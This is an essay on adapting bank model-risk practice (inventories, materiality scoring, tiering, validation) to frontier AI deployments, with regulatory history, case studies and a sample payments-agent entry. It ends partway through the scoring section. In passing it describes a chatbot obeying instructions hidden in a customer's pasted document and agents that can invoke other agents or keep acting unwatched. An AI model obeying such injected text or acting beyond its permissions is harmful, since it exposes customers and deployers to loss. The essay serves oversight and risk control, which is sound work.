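# Tiering frontier AI deployments by materiality: what bank model inventories offer and where they fail

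## How banks list, rank and check their models

Banks use model risk management to limit the harm from mathematical models that are wrong or misused. A bank lists its models, ranks each by how much damage its failure could cause, and has people who did not build the model test and criticise it. These reviewers put more effort into higher-ranked models. Bank supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada have published guidance on this process.

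AI labs, which train frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time), and deployers, which use a lab's model in their own work or products, have a sorting problem similar to the banks'. A large deployer may run one AI model in hundreds of places, and it does not have the staff or time to examine them all as closely as the riskiest one deserves. Whether the banks' procedure would help depends on what goes on the list, what the ranking measures, who criticises the models and what power those critics have. It also depends on vocabulary, since several banking terms, including "model", have a narrower meaning in a bank than in an AI lab.

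### Models and model risk

A credit score is about the plainest example of a model in the banking sense. A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to repay. It takes its records of past borrowers, with what it knew about each at the time of the loan (missed payments, existing debts, years of credit history), looks up which of them later defaulted, and fits a formula that estimates default from the rest. A common choice of formula is logistic regression:

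$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

The $x$'s are facts about the applicant, the $b$'s are weights fitted to the past borrowers, and $p$ is the estimated probability of default. The lender rescales $p$ into a score that is higher for safer borrowers, and declines applicants who score below a chosen cut-off.

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is known by the number of its covering letter, SR 26-2. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method or system that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that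 done in spreadsheets, and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them. So a credit score is a model, while a line of code that declines every applicant under eighteen is ordinary software. AI researchers use the word far more loosely, for any trained network, including one that writes essays or computer programs.

Model risk has two sources. The first is an error in the model, as when a lender fits its score to borrowers from good years and the score underestimates default in a recession. The second is misuse, as when a bank applies a score built for salaried mortgage applicants to shopkeepers. The agencies stress this second source, writing that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if a bank misapplies it.

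They also confine model risk to adverse *financial* consequences, which suits a bank supervisor but is too narrow for AI. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice may cost its deployer almost nothing, because the harm falls on the customer. For AI, the term has to cover any harm from decisions or actions based on a wrong or misused model.

### From inherent risk to materiality

The agencies' method for assessing a model's risk starts with inherent risk, which comes from the model itself. Inherent risk depends on the developers' assumptions, the model's complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of the available data. It rises with the model's complexity and with the number or importance of its assumptions.

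A bank cannot decide where to focus its effort from a model's inherent risk alone. Suppose a credit score puts the chance of default at 2% for a group of borrowers whose true chance is 4%. If each loan is $10,000 and a default loses all of it, the bank expects to lose $200 per loan but loses $400 on average. The same error in the same formula costs a bank with 100 such loans $20,000 more than it expected, on average, and a bank with 100,000 of them $20 million more.

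Those two banks differ in exposure, meaning how much a bank's decisions depend on the model's output. A bank can often put a number on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio that the model covers. The agencies also consider purpose, meaning what the model is for, which they treat as a matter of judgement. For example, they say that a model a bank uses to meet regulatory requirements, or to manage its own financial risks, is generally riskier than a model with neither use.

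A model's materiality depends on both exposure and purpose. Either can raise it, so a model with little money at stake may still rank high because a regulator relies on its results. If the exposure is small and the purpose is minor, the bank may classify the model as immaterial. The bank then needs to do little more than identify the model, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that would make it material later.

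In the last step, a bank assesses the overall magnitude of model risk, which reflects inherent risk "in the context of" materiality. The agencies give no formula or weights for combining the two, so two competent banks could combine the same facts differently. The ranking is clear in extreme cases but harder in the middle. For example, an elaborate neural network that predicts how many people will visit a branch on a Tuesday has higher inherent risk than a short, well-understood regression that sets the bank's reserves against bad loans. But if the network fails, the branch has too many tellers that day, so the bank should check the regression first.

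The agencies also want banks to look at risk in aggregate, because models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods can fail at the same time.

### Inventory, tier, validation and effective challenge

Four more terms name the working parts of the procedure.

The *inventory* is the list of models a bank maintains, with each one's owner, use, rank and status. The agencies say it should hold enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and together.

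A *tier* is the rank that sets how much checking a model gets. Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), calls this a "model risk rating" and bases it on the model's weaknesses and the materiality of its effects. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the rating determines how often and how deeply reviewers look at the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. In a three-tier scheme with Tier 1 at the top, a bank would put its loan-loss regression in Tier 1 and its branch-visit forecast in Tier 3.

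*Validation* means testing whether a model works as intended for its stated use and where it fails. For a credit score, a validator would check whether the inputs and formula make sense, then compare predictions with outcomes, such as whether about 2% of borrowers rated as having a 2% chance of default did default. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should then warn the people concerned of the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

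For critical review to count as *effective challenge*, the agencies say reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Even an excellent reviewer's challenge is ineffective if the business side can ignore it.

### The guidance since 1997

Credit scores were an early concern of bank supervisors. The OCC issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. It withdrew that guidance and several later documents in April 2026, in the bulletin that accompanied its new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance for models in general on 4 April 2011, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017.

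Britain followed with *SS1/23* (2023), a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and is addressed to firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. The first of its five principles covers identifying models and classifying their risk. The principles apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, "regardless of technology", including vendors' models. The statement mentions AI by name, but only as one modelling technique among others.

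Canada has gone further than the US in covering AI. OSFI published the final E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and it requires only "results" as output, whereas the US agencies require "quantitative estimates". On a plain reading, a system that drafts letters to customers is a model under OSFI's definition. OSFI also lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors that can affect its rating, and expects that models that learn continuously and make decisions on their own may become common.

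SR 26-2, dated 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7 in the United States. It is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They attributed the rewrite to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling over that time, though they left out the most conspicuous of those advances.

### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

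A footnote to the definition of a model in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, often through other software). The Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a machine-learning classifier that flags suspicious card transactions but not to a chatbot that answers the cardholder's questions about the flag.

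In the meantime, according to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of governance and controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Each bank therefore decides for itself which controls its chatbots and agents need.

The agencies seem to think that the old principles fit the new systems well enough, but that nobody can yet write down how to apply them. The only reasons they give for the exclusion are novelty and speed, and they never argue that materiality or effective challenge would make no sense for a chatbot. In the bulletin, the OCC also announced a plan to ask the public for information on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) also attributes the exclusion to the pace of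 progress, which makes definitive guidance impractical, and says banks still have to face the risks. By June 2026, supervisors had begun to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

Still, the exclusion left large American banks for some months with detailed federal principles for their regressions but none written for the systems that change fastest and that they know least about. Part of that gap closed in the autumn. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September an umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published a guide for examiners that includes risk tiers. On 4 November the OCC issued its own framework "to support OCC examiners in evaluating banks' use of super intelligence" (*Super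 Intelligence*, OCC, 2026).

The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the April principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI. The framework has sixteen components, running from the permitted use of a system to internal audit, and an illustrative tiering scheme. The OCC calls it a living document and expects to revise it regularly. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, some principles of model risk management may also be instructive for generative and agentic systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to the use. This further supports reading April's footnote as a postponement.

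### Why the OCC writes "super intelligence"

The OCC uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what others call AI, a change of name that came from the White House. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House objected that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, and Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's stated reason, which is that the most advanced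 current systems "do much more than imitate or automate" separate parts of human thinking.

Legally, SI still covers whatever the existing statute defines as AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. This includes a modest fraud classifier. The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the order leaves statutes, regulations and other earlier documents unchanged, which is why the April guidance uses "AI" throughout and the November framework uses "SI". The order also asks the president's science adviser to draft a new legal definition for Congress, so the two terms could still come to mean different things. "AI" remains the normal word outside the federal executive, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep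 using it.

### How a frontier model differs from a credit score

SR 26-2 assumes that a model has a single purpose, as a credit score does. It says that development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and that a bank that extends a model beyond its purpose takes on extra risk and should consider fresh analysis. Such a statement for a frontier model would have to be so general that a validator could test nothing against it. The lab's customers find thousands of uses for the model, and the lab may never learn of most of them. Banks are customers too, and *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) is about their race to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots".

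Suppose one frontier model helps staff at one company draft internal documents and answers customers' questions as a chatbot at another. It also works as an agent that can start payments in a small pilot at a bank, and as a research agent that writes training code inside the lab that trained it. The model has no single materiality, because exposure and purpose differ across these uses. Tiers should therefore apply to the *deployment*, meaning one model, with its tools and permissions, put to one defined use. The April guidance already lends some support to this approach, since the agencies observe that a similar model may present different risks at two different banks.

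A bank that built its own credit score decides when to refit it, and until then the same applicant gets the same score. A deployer usually reaches a frontier model over the internet, on the lab's terms, and the lab can retrain or replace the model while the deployer's product keeps its name and appearance. The model may also give different answers to the same question. Banks have some experience with bought-in models. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies concede that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that a bank's own developers would have provided, and they hold that the principles still apply. But a validation report describes only the version that was tested, so it may not apply after the lab changes the model. According to the Morrison Foerster summary, the OCC treats non-determinism and reliance on "continuously updated models" as reasons to adapt how often and how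 independently a bank checks its models.

The sharpest difference is that a frontier model can act. A credit score leads to a loan only through a loan officer or a cut-off that somebody chose. SR 26-2 says harm may result from decisions made on a model's output. When an agent starts payments, the output is the payment itself, so a person can stop a bad one only if that check was deliberately built in. The OCC builds its framework around this point, suggesting that a bank classify a use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank has handed over and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Under the April guidance, that simple agent might not count as a model, because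 deterministic rules fall outside the definition.

The banking terms are hardest to apply to the lab's research agent. It has no loan portfolio whose size could measure exposure, and its purpose is neither regulatory nor financial. A mistake in the code it writes could pass into the next model the lab trains, and then into every deployment of that model.

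## Deciding what goes on the inventory

Whoever compiles an inventory must first decide what each entry represents. This is easy for a bank listing its credit scores, because each score has one purpose. With a frontier model, an entry could represent the model, the system (the model together with the instructions, data sources, tools and other software that a company has built around it), or the use.

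### Model, system or use

Suppose a bank runs a drafting assistant, a customer-service chatbot and a payments agent on one frontier model. An inventory that lists models has one entry for all three, so the bank has to give them the same tier. If the tier suits the payments agent, reviewers will examine the drafting assistant just as closely, although it tidies meeting notes. They will barely look at the payments agent if the tier suits the drafting assistant. When the bank finds a fourth use for the model, the risk grows but the inventory doesn't change.

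A list of uses has three entries, each with its own tier. But the three probably belong to three departments that know their tools by different product names, and the list doesn't connect them. Suppose the chatbot's team discovers that the model will follow instructions a customer has hidden in a pasted document. The payments agent reads invoices from outsiders, so it may well have the same weakness, but its owner has no reason to check.

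A list of systems would catch a change that lists of models or uses would miss. If the bank raises the agent's limit from $500 to $50,000 per payment, the model and the stated purpose stay the same, but one mistake can now cost a hundred times as much. But one system may serve many uses. An assistant open to every employee is a single system whether people ask it to shorten emails or to decide which complaints deserve an answer.

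The deployment is a better unit than any of the three, because it takes in the permissions as well as the use. It still needs a second list beside it, of shared components, with a link from each deployment to everything it depends on. For the bank above the links might look like this:

| Deployment | Frontier model | Text from outsiders | Customer records | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | yes | no | no | no |
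| Customer-service chatbot | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Payments agent | yes | yes | no | yes |

A reviewer reads along a row to see what a deployment relies on, and down a column to see who else needs to be told about a fault. Using the column for outsiders' text, a reviewer would have passed the chatbot team's discovery to the owner of the payments agent. Similarly, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) lets each business line keep its own inventory but also expects a firm-wide one, to show direct and indirect dependencies between models.

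Supervisors have not settled on one unit for the inventory. Canada's OSFI uses the model, with approved uses and dependencies as fields in its entry, but in its replies to comments on the draft guideline it leans towards treating each use as the unit. Institutions had asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses of a generative model, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for critical models. OSFI answered that they could decide ratings themselves, considering how they apply the model. It is hard to see how a bank could do that with one rating per frontier model. The OCC's November framework refers to "use cases" throughout.

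If a list of uses counts every task of every employee as a deployment, a bank with 50,000 staff will have a list that nobody can read or will maintain. A reasonable rule is to split an entry when its two parts would need different owners or might deserve different tiers. Drafting emails and drafting minutes can share an entry, but drafting letters that refuse a mortgage needs a separate one.

### What can stay off the list

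OSFI has institutions build the inventory in two steps. An institution first identifies all its models and records six facts about each: an ID, a name with a short description, the risk rating, the owner, the developer, and whether it came from inside the institution or from a vendor. It then decides which models carry more than negligible risk. Only those go on the inventory, where the institution adds eleven fields, including the version, the data sources, the limitations and the date of the next review. OSFI wants institutions to have a robust process for approving and tracking exemptions for negligible-risk models.

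The six-field record takes a few minutes to write and lets an auditor distinguish a model somebody judged harmless from one nobody noticed. Many drafting assistants would need only this record.

Whether a system counts as AI is a poor test for leaving it off the inventory. The US guidance excludes simple rule-based software, but the Prudential Regulation Authority says firms should consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to deterministic rules that are complex and have a material bearing on business decisions. The British approach is safer for agents, because a payment costs the same whether a neural network or ordinary code started it.

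The guidelines also differ on how long a model stays on the inventory. The US agencies describe inventories of models under development or in use. The British and Canadian guidelines include retired models too. The Prudential Regulation Authority explains that the grounds for retiring a model can inform later models, and that the old model can serve as a check on its successor. Keeping retired entries is more urgent for agents, because a team may stop using an agent but forget to cancel its passwords and access rights, so the agent can still act while nobody is watching it.

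### What an entry records

Bank model inventories already hold some of the fields that an AI deployment needs, such as owner, purpose, version and last review. The Prudential Regulation Authority adds a comparison of the model's intended and actual use, which is valuable for a tool as flexible as a frontier model. It also asks for "operating boundaries", meaning the range of data from which the developers estimated the model's parameters. A lender that fitted its credit-scoring model to loans of up to $500,000 knows where that range ends. A deployer cannot specify the range for a frontier model, since the lab chose the training data and may not describe it. The deployer can at least record what it has tested, such as languages, document types and amounts.

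Other fields are new because older models did not take actions. None of OSFI's seventeen fields is specifically for what a model may do or what replaces it if it fails, though the guideline asks for contingency plans elsewhere. The OCC's framework covers much of this. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may reach, which actions it could take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The inventory may then link these limits to the system's owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements.

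An entry for the payments agent could read as follows. Every detail is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and name | D-0417, supplier payments agent |
| Status | Pilot since 2 November 2026 |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable (a named person, with a named deputy) |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and start payment when they agree |
| Forbidden uses | Payroll, refunds, customer accounts, foreign currency, adding a payee or changing a payee's bank details |
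| Who may invoke it | Six accounts-payable staff; no other software agent |
| Permissions | Read the invoice mailbox and the purchase-order database; start payments of up to $500 each and $10,000 a day to 40 approved suppliers |
| Human review | Any mismatch with the purchase order; the first payment after a supplier changes its bank details |
| Data | Invoices, purchase orders, supplier bank details; no customer data |
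| Model version | The lab's dated release of August 2026, fixed until 31 March 2027 |
| Vendor | The lab, through a cloud provider |
| Shared components | Same model as the drafting assistant and the customer-service chatbot |
| Known limitations | Untested on handwritten invoices and on invoices in languages other than English |
| Fallback | Staff enter payments by hand; the duty manager can cancel the agent's access within five minutes (last drill: 20 October 2026) |
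| Tier | Tier 1, provisional until the pilot ends |
| Last review | 23 October 2026; the next is due on 29 January 2027, or earlier if the model version or a limit changes |

The bank should copy the permissions from the payment system's settings, because an owner who types them in from memory may record permissions that are out of date. The ban on other agents invoking this one should also have its own line. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) points out that when several agents work in one business process, one agent's output becomes the next one's input. A drafting assistant that could call the payments agent would in effect have a payment permission too, even if its own entry didn't list one.

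The owner field should hold a person's name. The American Banker piece proposes testing whether a bank can name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call.

### Finding the entries

The oldest way to fill an inventory is to ask departments what models they have. For example, each head of department might sign an annual statement that lists the department's models and confirms that the existing entries are right. OSFI expects institutions to survey the whole organisation periodically, and the Prudential Regulation Authority makes each model's owner accountable for keeping its entry accurate and current.

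Attestation finds only what people recognise and are willing to declare. A manager may not think of a scheduling program as AI. Even specialists lose track of models. In UK Finance's *Will you be caught out by PRA SS1/23?*, Simon Axon of the software company Teradata writes that few data scientists pay much attention to models they or their predecessors have already built. Teradata sells software for this problem, so Axon has an interest in making it sound hard, but his observation is believable.

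Procurement records are a check on people's memory. Contracts and invoices show what the company bought, from whom, and which department pays. They miss anything free, as well as AI that a vendor adds through an update to software the company already bought, because no new purchase takes place.

Network and spending logs fill some of these gaps. A company can search its network traffic for connections to the labs' servers, its cloud bills for model access charges, and its expense claims for personal subscriptions. These searches find tools that teams forgot or chose not to declare. The logs show that someone used a model but rarely why, so someone still has to ask the team to record the tool's purpose.

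A company also has to consider the tools it has forbidden. The American Banker piece asks whether banks have an auditable inventory that includes browser extensions, personal accounts on work computers and consumer tools outside the corporate network. Most institutions, it argues, have a policy against unsanctioned tools but still need evidence that staff follow it. A ban can even make the inventory less complete, because employees who declare a forbidden tool are admitting a breach and so will probably leave it off their attestation. A company might get more accurate answers by offering a period in which staff can declare tools without penalty.

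AI features inside vendors' software are probably the hardest to find. Their traffic goes to the vendor's servers along with the product's other traffic, and their cost is included in an ordinary licence fee. Axon mentions models embedded in products for fraud prevention and customer segmentation. The deployer has to ask the vendor which features use AI, whose model they use, and whether the deployer can switch them off. During OSFI's consultation, institutions raised the case of a vendor whose product contains generative AI from a further supplier. OSFI replied that a review of a vendor's model should include the models that feed it, but wrote no special rule for this case. It also made no allowance for vendors that refuse to hand over documentation. The duty therefore stays with the institution, which may have little leverage over a large software company except when the contract comes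 up for renewal.

All these methods start from the tools, but a company can also start from what it wants to protect. Axon advises following the data, because anyone who can trace a dataset can find the models that use it. The same approach works for actions. A payment system keeps a list of the accounts allowed to start a payment. If the bank checks which of these accounts belong to software, it will find every agent that can start a payment through the system with its own account, including any that nobody declared. The check would miss an agent that uses an employee's login.

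Comparing two searches also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If attestation finds $n_1$ deployments, the logs find $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, then, assuming that the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 120 deployments from attestation, 90 from the logs and 60 in both, the estimated total is 180. The company has found 150 different deployments, so about 30 are still missing. The real number is likely to be higher, because the searches are not independent. Both tend to find large, approved tools and miss private chatbot accounts that employees use on their phones.

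### How long the list gets

Published figures for the size of bank inventories are imprecise. Some institutions told OSFI that their models could number in the hundreds and that validating all of them would be onerous. Axon refers to potentially thousands of models across a bank, beyond the well-governed ones that calculate capital requirements. Neither figure comes from a count. OSFI's guideline also covers small insurers and branches of foreign banks, so "hundreds" doesn't indicate how many models the largest banks have.

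Either figure makes it impractical to give every entry the same scrutiny. Suppose a bank has 800 entries and a full validation takes two people six weeks. At 46 working weeks a year, validating everything annually would take about 210 people. If 80 entries get the full validation and the other 720 get one person-week each, the bank needs fewer than 40.

### What a lab would list

A lab starts from the opposite position to a deployer's. It knows its models thoroughly and most of their uses hardly at all.

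A lab's list of components would begin with the models it has released, with a separate line for each version that customers can still use and for variants such as a copy with some safety filters removed for approved security researchers. Internal checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, would come next. A training run can produce a great many, most of them kept only in case the run crashes. A lab could sensibly add a checkpoint to the list when anyone first gets permission to run it for something other than routine tests. Bank practice supports listing models this early, since both the British and the American guidance include models under development.

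A checkpoint can still be high-risk even if the public cannot reach it. When institutions asked to narrow the rules on deployment, OSFI warned them to pay special attention to models outside the production environment, the controlled setting in which a company runs its approved software. Such a model may deserve a higher risk rating than expected because it lacks the protection of that setting's controls. An internal checkpoint may likewise run without the filters, usage limits and monitoring that the lab applies to its public product.

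The lab's internal agents are deployments too and need full entries. For a research agent that writes training code, the permissions field would record which code it can change, how much computing power it can use, and whether a person must approve its changes before a training run includes them. Its shared-components field is unusual because it should name both the model the agent depends on and the next model, which the agent helps to make.

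A lab with thousands of customers cannot keep an inventory entry for how each one uses its models, and many would object if it read their traffic to write one. It could still ask its largest customers, and any that want access to riskier abilities, to declare what they use the model for, and then record which model version each declared use relies on. Each of these customers would keep the detailed entry for its own use, including the owner and the fallback. The lab would then know whom to warn when it finds a fault.

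### Gaps in JPMorgan's trade surveillance

JPMorgan's trade surveillance failure is relevant to any inventory, although it did not involve a list of models. Banks use surveillance software to search records of orders and trades for misconduct by their traders and clients. The software can examine only the records it receives, so a bank needs a complete list of the trading venues (exchanges and other platforms) where it is active, and complete data from each one.

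In March 2024 the OCC (2024) fined JPMorgan's national bank $250 million after finding that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues around the world. The order also found that the bank lacked adequate governance over the venues where it was active and that the monitoring programme had been deficient since at least 2019, according to BankersOnline's *OCC fines JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A. for inadequate monitoring*. The Federal Reserve added a penalty of $98 million. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* reported that the bank neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings.

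Two months later, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, gave the fullest account of the causes. The CFTC (2024) imposed a $200 million penalty on JPMorgan's securities arm and agreed to offset $100 million of it against what the group paid the other two regulators. This time the firm admitted the facts about the extent of the gaps and their causes. Between 2014 and 2021, it had failed to feed billions of order messages on one US exchange into its surveillance systems. By its own account, the messages came largely from three significant algorithmic trading firms that used its sponsored access to the market. The gap therefore affected important business with large clients.

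JPMorgan had a check that might have caught the problem, a quarterly reconciliation to make sure that some of its order and trade data was complete. But the firm left out data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. The error was in JPMorgan's own configuration of the feeds, so accurate exchange records could not prevent it. The firm discovered the gaps in 2021, while connecting to a new exchange.

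In the CFTC's account, the firm already had clients trading on the exchange, so a longer list of venues would not have helped. A deployer could make the same mistake if it had a perfect inventory entry for its chatbot but a third of the conversations never reached the software that checks for harmful answers. The most likely "golden source" in a company that uses AI is its approved gateway, the single connection through which staff are supposed to reach outside models. The company can test the gateway by sending a known number of messages through it and counting how many arrive in the monitoring records.

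The OCC required JPMorgan to seek its non-objection before adding a trading venue, and to hire an independent third party to assess the programme. A deployer can set a similar precondition by refusing to issue a model access key or payment permission to any software without an inventory number. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports that the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason. JPMorgan had told the CFTC that it had closed the gaps by 2023.

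### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification calculator

In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed an error in a tool it used to decide which struggling borrowers qualified for easier mortgage terms. The tool had miscalculated attorneys' fees. As a result, the bank denied those terms, or failed to offer them, to about 625 customers who qualified, and it later foreclosed on about 400 of them. It set aside $8 million to compensate the customers. In November 2018, after further review, it raised the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

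In its quarterly filings, the bank calls this an underwriting tool but does not say whether the tool was on its model inventory or had been independently validated. The case is therefore not evidence that model risk management failed, or that the tool had not gone through it.

It does show why the boundary of the list matters. On its own, a sum of attorneys' fees looks like the simple arithmetic that the current US definition excludes, although the guidance in force in 2018 defined models more broadly, including methods built on mathematical theories. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts "calculators" among the quantitative methods that firms should test for correct implementation, even where they are not models. A bank might leave such a tool out if it decided what to list by technical sophistication, even though the tool would rank near the top if judged by what happens to a customer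 when the answer is wrong.

### The US government's AI inventories

The US government has tried listing AI by use, publicly and on a large scale. A December 2020 executive order required most civilian agencies to inventory their AI use cases every year and publish what they could. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results for 23 agencies in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of the agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total. Only five of those 20 had given comprehensive information about every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or inaccuracies.

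These agencies had a legal duty to report, a common set of instructions and an auditor. A company sending out its first AI questionnaire should expect to do worse. The audit could also find blank fields more easily than missing uses, because blank fields are visible in the inventory, while finding a missing use requires searching the agency some other way.

In July 2025 the GAO reported that the number of AI uses at 11 selected agencies had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that their generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. Some of this growth may reflect better reporting rather than new use, and the totals alone don't show how much. The government-wide inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses when first published that December, and agencies had marked 227 of them, roughly one in eight, as potentially affecting people's rights or safety.

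## Scoring materiality and assigning a tier

A complete inventory gives a company hundreds of unranked entries. To rank them, the company has to decide which facts make one deployment matter more than another, then use those facts to assign each deployment a single tier. The Federal Reserve's April guidance names exposure and purpose but gives no formula for combining them. Other supervisors name more facts but also let banks decide most of the calculation.

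### The factors supervisors use

The Prudential Regulation Authority asks British banks to assess a model's materiality and its complexity. Materiality again combines purpose with exposure, which can include the number of customers a model applies to. Complexity is close to what the US agencies call inherent risk. For newer techniques, the Authority suggests also considering whether the model uses unstructured data, such as free text, and how explainable its results are.

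Complexity is not much help in ranking uses of a frontier model. If a bank's drafting assistant, chatbot and payments agent all run on the same model, they would all score high on complexity, because all three take in free text and nobody can fully explain any of them. The score would separate them from the bank's regression models, but the bank would have to use materiality to rank them against each other.

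OSFI's factors fit AI somewhat better. When assigning a model risk rating, an institution may consider the size, importance and growth of the portfolio a model covers, and the possible operational, security and financial effects. It may also consider the model's purpose, complexity and autonomy, the reliability of its data, its effects on customers, and regulatory risk. Including growth is sensible because a small portfolio that doubles every year may be large by the next review.

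The OCC's list covers systems that act more fully than the other lists do. Morrison Foerster gives nine factors: the consequence of a decision, its reversibility, the customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance (where the system came from), the scope of its permissions, and its interdependencies with other systems. Several of these would distinguish two agents with the same stated purpose. An agent that can pay only 40 approved suppliers has narrower permissions than one that can pay anybody. If it queues payments overnight and staff can cancel them in the morning, its mistakes are also easier to reverse than those of an agent that pays instantly.

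The OCC wrote its list for examiners, who are to tailor their work to the materiality of each use. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document and that nothing in it is enforceable. Banks will probably study it anyway, since it describes what examiners may ask.

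State examiners had received their own guide, which includes risk tiers, seven weeks earlier. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group behind the guide, announced it on 16 September in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The guide applies to state-chartered banks and to state-licensed financial companies that are not banks. It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026), and Pape reported that it also sets out questions and documents examiners may use. An examiner may therefore arrive at a state-chartered bank with a set of tiers already in mind, and the bank would benefit from being able to explain how its own tiers differ.

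### Scoring the four deployments

A company could score all nine of the OCC's factors, but some overlap and others barely distinguish deployments that share a model. For example, explainability will be about the same for everything built on one frontier model. Five factors are enough to show how scoring works: consequence, irreversibility, exposure, autonomy and data sensitivity. Each gets a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most worrying.

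The scores need definitions before anyone uses them. For consequence, 1 could mean wasted time, 3 a loss to a customer that the company can put right, and 5 a serious injury, a very large loss or harm that spreads well beyond the company. Irreversibility could range from an error that someone can undo in minutes to a permanent one. Autonomy could range from suggestions that a person can accept or reject to long chains of actions that nobody reviews before they happen.

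The scores below are illustrative, like the deployments themselves.

| Deployment | Consequence | Irreversibility | Exposure | Autonomy | Data sensitivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Payments agent (pilot) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Lab's research agent | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |

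The drafting assistant has high exposure because most of the staff use it, but a bad draft wastes only a few minutes. The chatbot talks to every customer but cannot change their accounts, and the company can usually correct a wrong answer. The payments agent handles very little money during the pilot, but it still gets a 5 for consequence because an agent connected to the payment system could lose a lot of money if its limits failed. It also gets a 5 for irreversibility because money that reaches a fraudster's account may be impossible to recover.

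The research agent scores 5 for consequence because its mistakes could pass into the lab's next model and from there to every customer. It scores 4 for irreversibility because the lab could retrain the model, at great expense, but might not notice the fault until after release.

### Taking an average

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted average. If $s_i$ is the score on factor $i$ and $w_i$ the weight the company gives that factor, the overall score is

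$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

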